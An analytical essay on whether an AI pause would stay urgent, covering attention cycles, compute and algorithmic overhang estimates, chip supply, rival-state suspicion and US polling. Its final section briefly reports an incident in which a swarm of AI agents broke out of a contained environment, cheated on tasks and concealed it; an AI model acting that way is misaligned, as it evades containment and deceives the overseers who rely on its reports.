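# Would an AI pause stay urgent? How growing overhang and rival states affect attention, preparation and pressure to resume

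## What the argument claims

An AI pause is a halt to building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Companies could agree to one, a government could impose one at home, or states could agree to one by treaty. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. Thousands of people signed it. Later that year, forecasters, researchers and activists debated the idea. Nearly all of them thought AI was dangerous, but the blogger Scott Alexander reported in his summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one could work, or whether it would do any good.

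Even if governments could start a pause, it might not last, because they tend to halt something when many people are alarmed about it, and the halt then removes much of what alarmed them. The 2026 post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes a pause or slowdown as fairly likely after a string of incidents, above all the "HuggingFace hack", named for a platform that hosts AI models. Support driven by such incidents could shrink as they became rarer, though they would not stop, since people would keep using and misusing existing systems. Funding could fall too. *What happens if we have another AI winter* points out that many donors to AI safety hold wealth tied to AI stocks, so a commercial slump could reduce their funding just as the public turns against people it now regards as alarmists. A pause that lowered the same stocks could plausibly have the same effect.

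### How attention fades

The standard account of this kind of decay is *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs. In it, Downs argues that public attention to a domestic problem passes through five stages, almost always in the same order. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and worries some experts, but the public takes little notice. The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when a dramatic event alarms people and they believe for a while that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, they learn how much fixing it would require, including sacrifices by groups that profit from present arrangements. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the thought because it threatens them, and others get bored, while a newer issue enters its own second stage. In the final, post-problem stage,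 attention stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt only a minority directly, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to be unexciting, or no longer exciting. American television showed the city riots of the 1960s every night, and when the riots stopped, interest in their causes fell sharply. An AI pause fits this description well. Systems that have not been built have not hurt anyone yet, AI companies and their customers lose from a pause, and a successful pause produces no exciting events.

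Fading attention need not end a policy, though. Downs noticed that agencies and programmes founded at the height of concern almost always survive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The areas varied, and in transportation the yearly rate fell slightly, with 20 changes in the 1950s and 22 in the longer period from 1970 to mid-1982. Counting reorganisations is also a rough way to measure effort, as Peters and Hogwood concede. Still, their evidence makes it reasonable to expect that an inspectorate founded in the first months of a pause could outlive the alarm that led to it, partly through inertia.

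The effect of public boredom then depends largely on whether development resumes by default. In an interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a "moratorium" to a "pause", because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, while a moratorium obliges society to find a compelling reason for reversing the ban. (Both are pauses in the broad sense of a halt.) Boredom makes resumption more likely if the halt ends automatically, and less likely if the ban stands until somebody makes the case against it.

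People also disagree about whether pausing uses up political will. Some who want to pause later rather than now believe "pausing credit" is limited and would keep it for the crucial months. Katja Grace, in *AI pause* (2026), argues that a first pause would make a second one easier, because the machinery for pausing would already exist and the public would have seen its institutions change the course of a technology. One commenter replied that going through the Covid-19 restrictions once may have made people less willing to accept them again.

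### The counter-argument in six steps

The reply to the worry is that AI differs from the problems Downs had in mind, because a pause would stop the new systems while leaving their ingredients to improve. As a chain it runs:

1. Inputs to AI, meaning chips and algorithms, keep improving during the pause.
2. So the overhang grows: developers could make a larger and larger jump in capability if the restriction went away.
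3. The people who matter notice this, in governments above all.
4. Rival states suspect one another of secret work.
5. So urgency persists, where it would have drained out of an ordinary moratorium.
6. The urgency goes into preparation, that is, into work that makes later AI development safer, such as safety research, verification and better defences.

Nobody appears to have published these six steps as a single argument, so the chain is reconstructed from pieces of the pause debate. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which *Pause For Thought* quotes at length, is an early piece that joins several of the steps. Belrose argued that AI progress in countries outside a pause sets a deadline for those inside it, and that political pressure to lift the pause grows as the outsiders catch up. That covers much of steps 1, 4 and 5, but the essay's ending is the opposite of step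 6. The essay also concerns countries that openly stayed out of the pause, whereas the chain depends on suspicion among countries that joined.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the most exact mechanism for that suspicion, modelling a pause between a leader and a follower as a game. Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) keeps growing even while everyone complies. This shrinks the response window, the time a state has to detect a rival's secret advance and act before it loses its position, even if the capability gap between the two stays fixed. A state could therefore have more reason to be nervous than it did a year earlier, even if it trusts its rival just as much.

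*We're not ready* is a source for the argument's hopeful ending. With "very low confidence", it favors a ban on larger training runs even if the ban did nothing to slow hardware or algorithms, because the ban would send a strong signal about how serious the threat is and how urgently protective measures are needed. In that essay, the urgency comes from the signal rather than from a growing overhang, and signals can fade in the way Downs described.

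Steps 2 and 4 are better known as objections to pausing. Alexander raises both against the simplest proposal, a six-month halt, objecting that hardware would keep improving, so companies would make up the lost progress in one jump, and that a country that stopped alone would let its rival catch up. The argument treats these two effects as reasons a pause would stay urgent, but it doesn't answer either objection. If the overhang holds officials' attention, it does so by making the end of the pause more dangerous.

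### Overhang and the deployment gap

Step 2 does not follow automatically from step 1. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple models. In one, a developer that resumes after a pause catches up with where it would have been anyway. In the other, progress restarts at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so there is no overhang, however many chips have accumulated. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, partly because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. It adds that if a restriction is stable and nobody can evade it, overhang makes no difference to progress, because the jump never happens. But the argument requires only that overhang frighten people, which it could still do.

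The size of the overhang also depends on whether a treaty limits compute or capability. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a treaty caps every training run at C operations, while the largest run that developers could afford grows to P. If algorithms have efficiency A, the treaty permits effective compute of C × A, and developers could otherwise reach P × A. The overhang is the ratio of the two, P/C, so better algorithms make the permitted systems stronger without adding to the overhang. Suppose the treaty instead caps capability at the level that C operations achieved with the original algorithmic efficiency, A₀. The ratio becomes (P × A)/(C × A₀), and better algorithms increase the overhang too. If P is ten times C and A is three times A₀, the overhang is a factor of 10 under the compute cap and 30 under the capability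 cap.

Overhang is easy to confuse with the deployment gap, the difference between what existing AI systems can do and what people and firms use them for. Tom Reed's summary of a 2026 interview uses the phrase "product overhang" for this gap. The guest argued that society could spend years learning to use current models even if all training of new ones stopped. During a pause, the deployment gap would probably shrink as firms adopted existing systems, while the overhang would grow. A visible effect of AI on jobs in the third year of a pause would reflect wider use of existing systems and would not be evidence that the overhang had grown.

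### What exactly stops

Three kinds of halt are called a pause. A training cap forbids training runs above some size or systems above some capability. A research halt forbids work on better algorithms. A halt to chip production stops the supply of new hardware, although existing chips keep running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the choice matters because capability comes from both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one lets AI improve through the other. A ban on releasing new models is a weaker measure and not a pause in this sense, because developers would still learn from training, as AI Impacts notes.

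The six steps best describe a cap on training, because chips and algorithms keep improving under it and everyone knows that they do. A pause that also covered research and chip production would remove most of step 1, which is supposed to keep people worried. The pause that is safest on paper may therefore also be the one people are most likely to lose interest in. Suspicion might keep them somewhat worried, because a research halt is hard to check. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, writes in an essay on restraining AI capabilities that the United States might be able to satisfy itself that China is building no new data centres, but could hardly be as confident that China has no secret state project on algorithms.

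### Salience, urgency and political will

Salience is how prominent an issue is in the minds of the public and of officials. Urgency is the belief that somebody must act soon. Political will is the readiness of those in power to accept the drawbacks of acting, and Carlsmith calls it the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. Urgency can be high while salience is low, for example if a pause vanished from the newspapers while a few dozen defence officials grew more anxious about it every month. Step 5 requires only urgency. Political will does not guarantee the ability to act. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that smuggled and legally exported chips, along with methods for training across many small sites, could take away governments' ability to restrain AI even when most people agree that restraint is necessary. Growing inputs may therefore weaken the pause while keeping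 people worried.

The argument depends on step 3 more than it seems to. Downs held that public alarm mostly does not track real conditions, and that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than when it does. If that holds for AI, a growing overhang does not guarantee attention. Some person or institution has to measure it and report it to people who listen. Rivalry might help, since states pay intelligence services to look for this sort of thing. But Downs wrote about domestic issues, and although Petersen has applied the model to foreign policy, public attention to a rival may follow a quite different pattern from official attention.

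The counter-argument therefore distinguishes dormant technologies from active ones. A halted technology is dormant if its inputs are not improving much and no rival is thought to be pursuing it. It is active if its inputs keep improving, a rival is pursuing it, or both. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, are close to dormant. A factory might make them illegally, but they are no more powerful than they were decades ago, and no government fears that a rival's secret supply will leave it defenceless. Nuclear weapons during a halt in testing are the obvious precedent for an active technology.

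### Why the last step can fail alone

Steps 1 to 5 would all hold in a case where two states have kept to a training cap for three years and each has far more chips than at the start. Intelligence officers on both sides tell their ministers that the other state could be training in secret, and the ministers believe them. The ministers might then fund safety research and inspections. They might just as well order their own developers to prepare to restart within weeks, because the other side may do so first, or make the cap permanent, because they decide that the jump in capabilities after a restart has become too dangerous. The first five steps establish that the ministers see the situation as urgent, but not which of these responses they would choose.

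Step 4 may even work against step 6. Judging whether a new system is safe can require access to a developer's most sensitive methods. Carlsmith expects states to resist showing these to an international body that might leak them to a rival, especially a rival they suspect of running a secret programme. Joint safety research faces a milder form of this problem, but preparation a state can do alone, such as hardening its own networks against AI-assisted attack, does not.

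## How much capability builds up during a pause

The first two steps of the argument are about quantities: the inputs to AI keep growing during a pause, and the jump that developers could make afterwards grows with them. Under a cap on training that leaves research and chip production legal, the effective compute of the largest run a developer could afford is a product of three factors:

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

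Buying more chips raises the first factor, better chips raise the second, and better algorithms raise the third. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that measures AI progress, reports that the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying those two rates gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute since 2020.

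A training cap stops training runs from growing, but the amount of compute that developers could put into a run can keep growing. If the compute that a fixed budget buys grows 1.49 times a year, the same budget would buy about 7.3 times as much after five years.

For a quick jump, though, the chips already sitting in data centres matter more than the chips a developer could order. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. This is growth in sales, and the stock of chips would keep growing even if sales went flat. Suppose sales had always grown 2.5 times a year. The stock would then equal about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate, and five years of flat sales would multiply it by about 5.6, ignoring chips that wear out. If sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the stock would multiply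 by about 98. (Both figures already include the better performance of newer chips, so multiplying them by 7.3 would count the same improvement twice.)

### Five years of better algorithms

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses a historical estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed to reach a given capability threefold each year. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold gain in efficiency (3⁵). If the pause halved the rate of progress, the yearly gain would be about 1.7-fold (the square root of three). Because gains compound, the five-year gain would then be only about 16-fold.

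The following totals combine hardware and algorithms for a five-year cap on training, assuming developers would devote the same share of their chips or budget to the largest run as before the cap.

| Hardware over five years | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 243 | 16 |
| Flat chip sales (5.6×) | about 1,400 | about 90 |
| Fixed budget, better chips (7.3×) | about 1,800 | about 110 |
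| Chip sales still growing (98×) | about 24,000 | about 1,500 |

These totals are the overhang under a capability cap. Under a compute cap, only the hardware part counts.

Frontier effective compute ordinarily grows about 15-fold a year, if training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. At that rate, even the largest total, a factor of 24,000, is about 3.7 years of ordinary progress, and a factor of 16 is about one year. A five-year cap would therefore store up roughly one to four years of progress. Developers could release more by giving a larger share of their chips to a single run or by training for longer, as they have been doing.

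The threefold rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once training after the main run is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Over five years, efficiency would grow 32-fold at a twofold yearly rate and 100,000-fold at a tenfold rate. The essay also gives a reason to doubt its best guess. At tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, although their designs aren't that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gap.

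Estimates higher than these measure how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Some gains of this kind come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Distillation matters a great deal for whether a rival can catch up, but it doesn't advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy. The older threefold figure may therefore be a better guide to overhang than the newer, higher ones.

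A compute cap also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, because the same capabilities take less compute to reach. The *International Agreement* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². If training efficiency triples each year, a system that needed 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, so nobody would need approval to train it. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. According to one estimate in the proposal, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

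### Whether algorithms improve without bigger experiments

All these rates of algorithmic progress come from years in which compute was growing very fast, and it's not clear that they would hold without that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90 percent going into experiments. How much a pause slows algorithmic progress may depend mostly on whether it limits the compute used for experiments.

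Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the sources of past gains in algorithmic efficiency, which an earlier study had estimated at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest standard of performance to 29 times at a higher one.

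Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the experiments could account for a 3,360-fold gain from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If the extrapolation is right, much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas was two old ideas helping more as training runs got bigger. But the extrapolation is long, since the largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusion is about runs of 10²³.

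*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has evidence that seems to point the other way. The paper lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

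That count leaves out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that ideas work at scale. It also gives a trivial innovation the same weight as the transformer. The compute required is growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that trend continues, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, the most that the *International Agreement* would allow in a single run.

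The two findings conflict less than they seem to. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips, so the most valuable idea of the period would have fitted under a very tight compute cap. Most of its value appeared only when developers trained far larger models. During a pause, researchers could therefore keep finding ideas with little compute and see modest gains at the permitted scale, while whoever first trained at full scale again would get the rest of the gain.

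Developers would not know which ideas to trust, though. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. After several years under a cap, developers would have a backlog of promising methods and would need large experiments to find the ones that fail. That should slow the jump in capability somewhat.

#### What happens when research effort stops growing

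Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to put a number on the slowdown. In their calibration, research effort, meaning people plus the compute for experiments, has grown about threefold a year, and so has algorithmic efficiency. The simplest model that fits this has each unit of effort adding the same absolute amount of efficiency. If A is efficiency and effort stays frozen from the start of a pause, then after t years

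A(t) / A(0) = 1 + t × ln 3

which is about 6.5 after five years, against 243 if effort keeps tripling. Progress continues, but it stops compounding. Other versions of the model are more forgiving, and if doubling the effort yields less than double the discoveries, the five-year figure rises.

Research effort might still grow during a pause, because AI systems now do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Under a cap on training, a company could not build a better AI researcher, but it could run many more copies of the one it had on chips freed by the cap. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger.

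The AI Futures Model, which forecasters use to project when AI will automate its own development, gives a milder slowdown than the frozen-effort formula. In one run, stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed the arrival of an automated coder (an AI that can take over a developer's programming) from 2030 to 2039. In the model, experiment compute accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Software progress slows gradually, averaging about half its normal rate over the first twelve years. This fits the halving assumption behind the factor of 16, but the average over the first five years would be higher than half, so the accumulated gain would be greater than 16-fold.

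The result depends heavily on timing. Freezing compute growth at the start of 2029 instead delayed the automated coder by only about a year, because most of the necessary chips were already in place. If AI is closer to automating research than the 2030 baseline assumed, a 2027 freeze would cause a shorter delay, more like that of the 2029 freeze.

This run stopped all compute growth, which a training cap doesn't do. If chips keep piling up and researchers may use them for experiments, algorithmic progress should slow much less. If the number of chips stops growing, algorithmic progress slows and the hardware overhang shrinks too. This makes the opposite corners of the table, 16 and 24,000, more plausible than they look, and the middle values less plausible. The main exception is a cap strict enough to cover experiments while chip sales continue.

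### Who would keep buying the chips

The hardware half of step 1 depends on continued spending. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post drafted in 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI. Chip designers would have less reason to invest, manufacturers would have less reason to expand their factories, and fewer people would enter the field. A commenter replied that a three-year pause could still end with training runs about 32,000 times larger in effective terms, assuming 64-fold gains in both hardware and algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The hardware figure looks much too high. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured, chips would improve by a factor of 3.3 over three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would add a factor of 27. With the same rise in spending, training runs would be about 700 times larger in effective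 terms.

A better point in the replies is that a cap on training leaves people free to use existing models, which takes chips. Chip makers already seem to be improving their products for this work. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Firms that spend a pause closing the deployment gap with existing AI would then help to pay for the overhang, because the chips they finance could later train something stronger. But chips tuned for running models would presumably add less to a training jump than their sales suggest.

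It is harder to believe that this demand would support anything like the present growth. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and says it is growing fourfold each year. A company with no new models to sell would struggle to sustain that growth. In an essay on why compute growth may slow, Epoch AI argues that investors fund one expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Under a training cap, they would be basing that decision on the earnings of aging models.

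Investment takes years to turn into chips, so the effect would be delayed. The essay estimates the delay at about half a year for buying tens of thousands of chips, one to three years for a very large data centre, and four to five years for a new chip factory. Much of the hardware for the first two years of a pause would already be on order when it began. The largest known AI data centre at the end of 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If a training cap began in January 2027 and owners didn't cancel half-built sites, the largest cluster would more than double in capacity within about a year. From the third year on, hardware growth would depend on demand for existing models.

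### Whether other technologies jumped after a halt

If inputs that improve during a pause regularly cause a burst of progress afterwards, other technologies should show the same pattern. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases and concluded that there are no good examples. Heninger searched several hundred graphs, from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies of technical records. A good example needed a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, then rapid growth back towards the old trend, driven by better inputs.

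The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and didn't resume properly until 1963. It was then extremely fast for two years, because builders could finally use jet engines, which had been developed for military aircraft during the gap. But the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. The graph for optical cables fits the pattern, but the cause was internal, as one generation of cable arrived late because it needed three design changes to work together. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as engineers found new designs.

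Prohibition, the ban on alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, might have been a test, since industry in general improved while the ban was in force. Heninger could find no usable data on the cost of production, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. Heninger also points to nuclear power, whose costs were falling in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would restore the costs of the 1960s. They don't expect prices to drop to where the old trend would have taken them by now. (A reader suggested interwar navies, but the tonnage data are too poor to settle the matter.)

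The large number of graphs makes this evidence against overhang look stronger than it is. Outside forces rarely stop a technology temporarily while its inputs keep improving, and Heninger doesn't say how many of the several hundred graphs include such a halt. If only a handful do, one partial match is not obviously a low rate.

A reader replying at AI Impacts suggested that AI might differ from most technologies because its bottleneck might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if developers weren't allowed to train frontier systems. The usual bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops when the technology is halted.

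That reply depends on continued demand for chips during a pause. During the gap in the land speed record, jet engines improved because air forces and airlines wanted them, and fast cars were a negligible part of the market. But AI accounts for a large share of the demand for advanced chips, and all of the demand for some kinds. Heninger therefore expects chips to improve more slowly under AI regulation. The reply holds only if people keep using existing AI on a large scale, so a pause that also restricted use would weaken it.

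### Catching up or carrying on

Developers still have to turn the inputs that accumulate during a pause into capability. If a pause lasts T years and they can recover a share c of the progress they missed, they get a jump worth c × T years and remain (1 − c) × T years behind where they would have been without the pause. Zach Stein-Perlman described the two extremes for AI Impacts, a catch-up model in which c is one and a restart model in which it is zero. The table of inputs shows between one and four years of stored progress out of five, which suggests that c is at most about 0.2 to 0.75 unless developers also commit a larger share of their chips.

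Stein-Perlman suggests asking how a training run the size of GPT-4's would have gone in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute is most of what matters, and a pause mainly lets it accumulate. If the result would have been far worse, or the run would have failed, then much of the progress since 2018 came from things that a pause interrupts. A related question is whether a developer with unlimited money could usefully make one enormous run today. If returns fall to almost nothing for runs much larger than any before, a big stock of chips doesn't help much until developers have gradually scaled up their runs.

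There is some reason to think developers would have to scale up in steps after a pause. At the usual pace of fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase in training compute takes almost three years. Developers could go faster with the chips already installed, but they would skip the intermediate runs from which they normally learn. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that progress in the other inputs also involves steps that have to happen in order, so large parts of an overhang might take nearly as long to work through after a pause as they would have without one.

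Stein-Perlman also describes several ways AI progress leads to more AI progress. New models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce data and speed up research. A pause weakens all of these effects, which lowers c. It doesn't eliminate them, since existing models would still bring in revenue and write code under a training cap.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks while research and development continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. If it is right, the developer recovers about 94 percent of the lost time, which is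 very close to the catch-up model.

The figure is a model's output, so it can't confirm that developers would recover so quickly. It also describes close to the easiest possible case for recovery. Over six weeks, nobody leaves the field, investors don't withdraw, and the experiments that would have informed the training run go ahead anyway. A cap lasting several years would cause much greater permanent losses. Lifland's comparison with another of Amodei's measures helps show where the delay comes from. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The forecasters' median estimate is that keeping to this rule throughout the automation of AI research would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The rule would cause several times more delay than six weeks without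 a training run.

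## Whether people would notice the build-up

Overhang is hard to see because a model that a developer could have trained, but didn't, never appears in products or sets records on tests as a new frontier model does. For step 3 of the argument to hold, somebody has to infer the overhang from the factors that create it.

Under a training cap, specialists could estimate the build-up by counting chips, reading new papers on algorithms and multiplying the two effects together. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that an official who asked how large the jump might be would get a range too wide to plan around.

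Governments should find hardware easier to track than algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare to each other. Inspectors could not count algorithmic ideas as they could count chips. The public would have neither kind of information and would mostly learn about AI from chatbots, employers, electricity bills and the news.

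### What stays in view

The table sorts the main signals, assuming that people may go on using existing models.

| Signal | Who mainly sees it | Under a training cap | If research and chip production stop too | What it reveals about overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI spreading into jobs | Public | Continues | Continues for some years | Nothing |
| Incidents and misuse | Public, governments | Continue | Continue | Very little |
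| Chip sales and new data centres | Governments, investors, neighbours | Continue | Mostly stop | The hardware part |
| Published algorithms | Specialists | Continue | Stop | The algorithmic part |
| Small models matching old frontier models | Specialists, some users | Continues | Mostly stops | The algorithmic part, roughly |
| New frontier models and records | Everyone | Stop, or slow down | Stop | Nothing |
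| Developers' warnings about their next model | Governments, public | Mostly stop | Stop | Nothing |

The deployment gap, in the first row, could supply news for a long time. In the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the share of American adults using AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 percent in April 2025 to 21 percent that November. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent. Yet 51 percent of adults didn't use chatbots at all, according to a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Half the country could still discover existing AI during a pause, but they would be noticing the deployment gap closing rather than the overhang growing.

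Small models are a better guide. If a phone could run a system that had needed a data centre three years earlier, even a casual user might conclude that algorithms had improved. But part of that improvement would come from distillation, and the signal would weaken once small models caught up with the frozen frontier, because after that they could only get cheaper.

How much algorithmic progress the public would see depends on the kind of cap. Under a compute cap, the permitted models would keep improving, at about 40 percent of the old pace on a logarithmic scale if efficiency tripled every year, so people would still see launches and records. Algorithmic progress would add to the overhang only under a capability cap, where people would mostly miss it because it wouldn't produce stronger models.

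Hardware is harder to miss, because a data centre is an enormous building that uses a lot of electricity. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. An earlier Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, found 37 percent in favour of a local data centre and 28 percent against. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre added $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. (These are different polls, so the gap between them isn't necessarily a trend.)

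Residents who fight these projects might incidentally follow the hardware part of the overhang quite closely, since each new site adds to it. But their complaint is largely about electricity bills, and a company could address much of it by paying for its own power supply, without reducing the overhang.

### Did attention fall after 2023?

If alarm about AI fades quickly, it should have shown signs of fading after the pause letter of March 2023. Good counts of news coverage in the months after the letter are scarce, so this section uses polls instead. The most useful series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

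| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 (wording slightly different) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 (3,488 adults) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points over eight months that included the letter, the launch of GPT-4 and most of ChatGPT's initial surge in users, so the series can't show how much the letter contributed. Concern has not fallen back in the three years since, although the issue-attention cycle would predict a decline.

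That is weaker evidence for a lasting pause than it looks, because developers kept releasing frontier models throughout those three years, and a pause would stop those releases. Concern also differs from salience, since a person can stay concerned about AI for years but rarely think about it.

Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, ran into this difference early on. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls pointing out to AI safety experts in Berkeley that the idea of a pause had polled well after the letter. They agreed, but said the issue wasn't salient to the public.

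Gallup's monthly question is a much stricter test of salience because it offers no list of issues to choose from. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone between July 1 and 19: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Less than half a percent, at most five or six people, gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts the category at 1 percent in August and September. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership and 13 percent named the cost of living. Some people who fear losing work to AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1 percent gave that answer in September.

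Elmore writes, without giving a source, that by mid-2026 Americans ranked AI danger as more important than abortion or guns. In Gallup's June figures, 1 percent of people named abortion, less than half a percent named technology, and nobody named guns. So few people name any of the three first that their order means very little.

AI had no peak in these 2026 figures to fall from, but other issues did:

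| Share naming the problem, 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | under 0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

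Mentions of immigration fell by more than half in the three months after February, and so did mentions of the war in the three months after April. Both falls are probably real, because Gallup's four-point margin of error applies to answers near 50 percent, and for answers this small it is more like two or three points. Mentions of the war then recovered most of their loss by September. If attention to AI followed the same pattern, an incident during a pause might hold the attention of a large share of the public for a few months, and the next incident could regain the attention of many of them.

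### The September 2026 alarm

The heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in the second week of September 2026, within a day or so of one another. Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies the immediate cause as an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for slowing the improvement of the best models. The week before, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's alignment science lead had echoed the warning.

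Martin also describes three slower influences. One was the Hugging Face hack that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and concealed it. Another was an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get the company's model to help with research that could lead to biological weapons. The third was the growing number of scientists giving warnings and of people seeing for themselves what AI could do.

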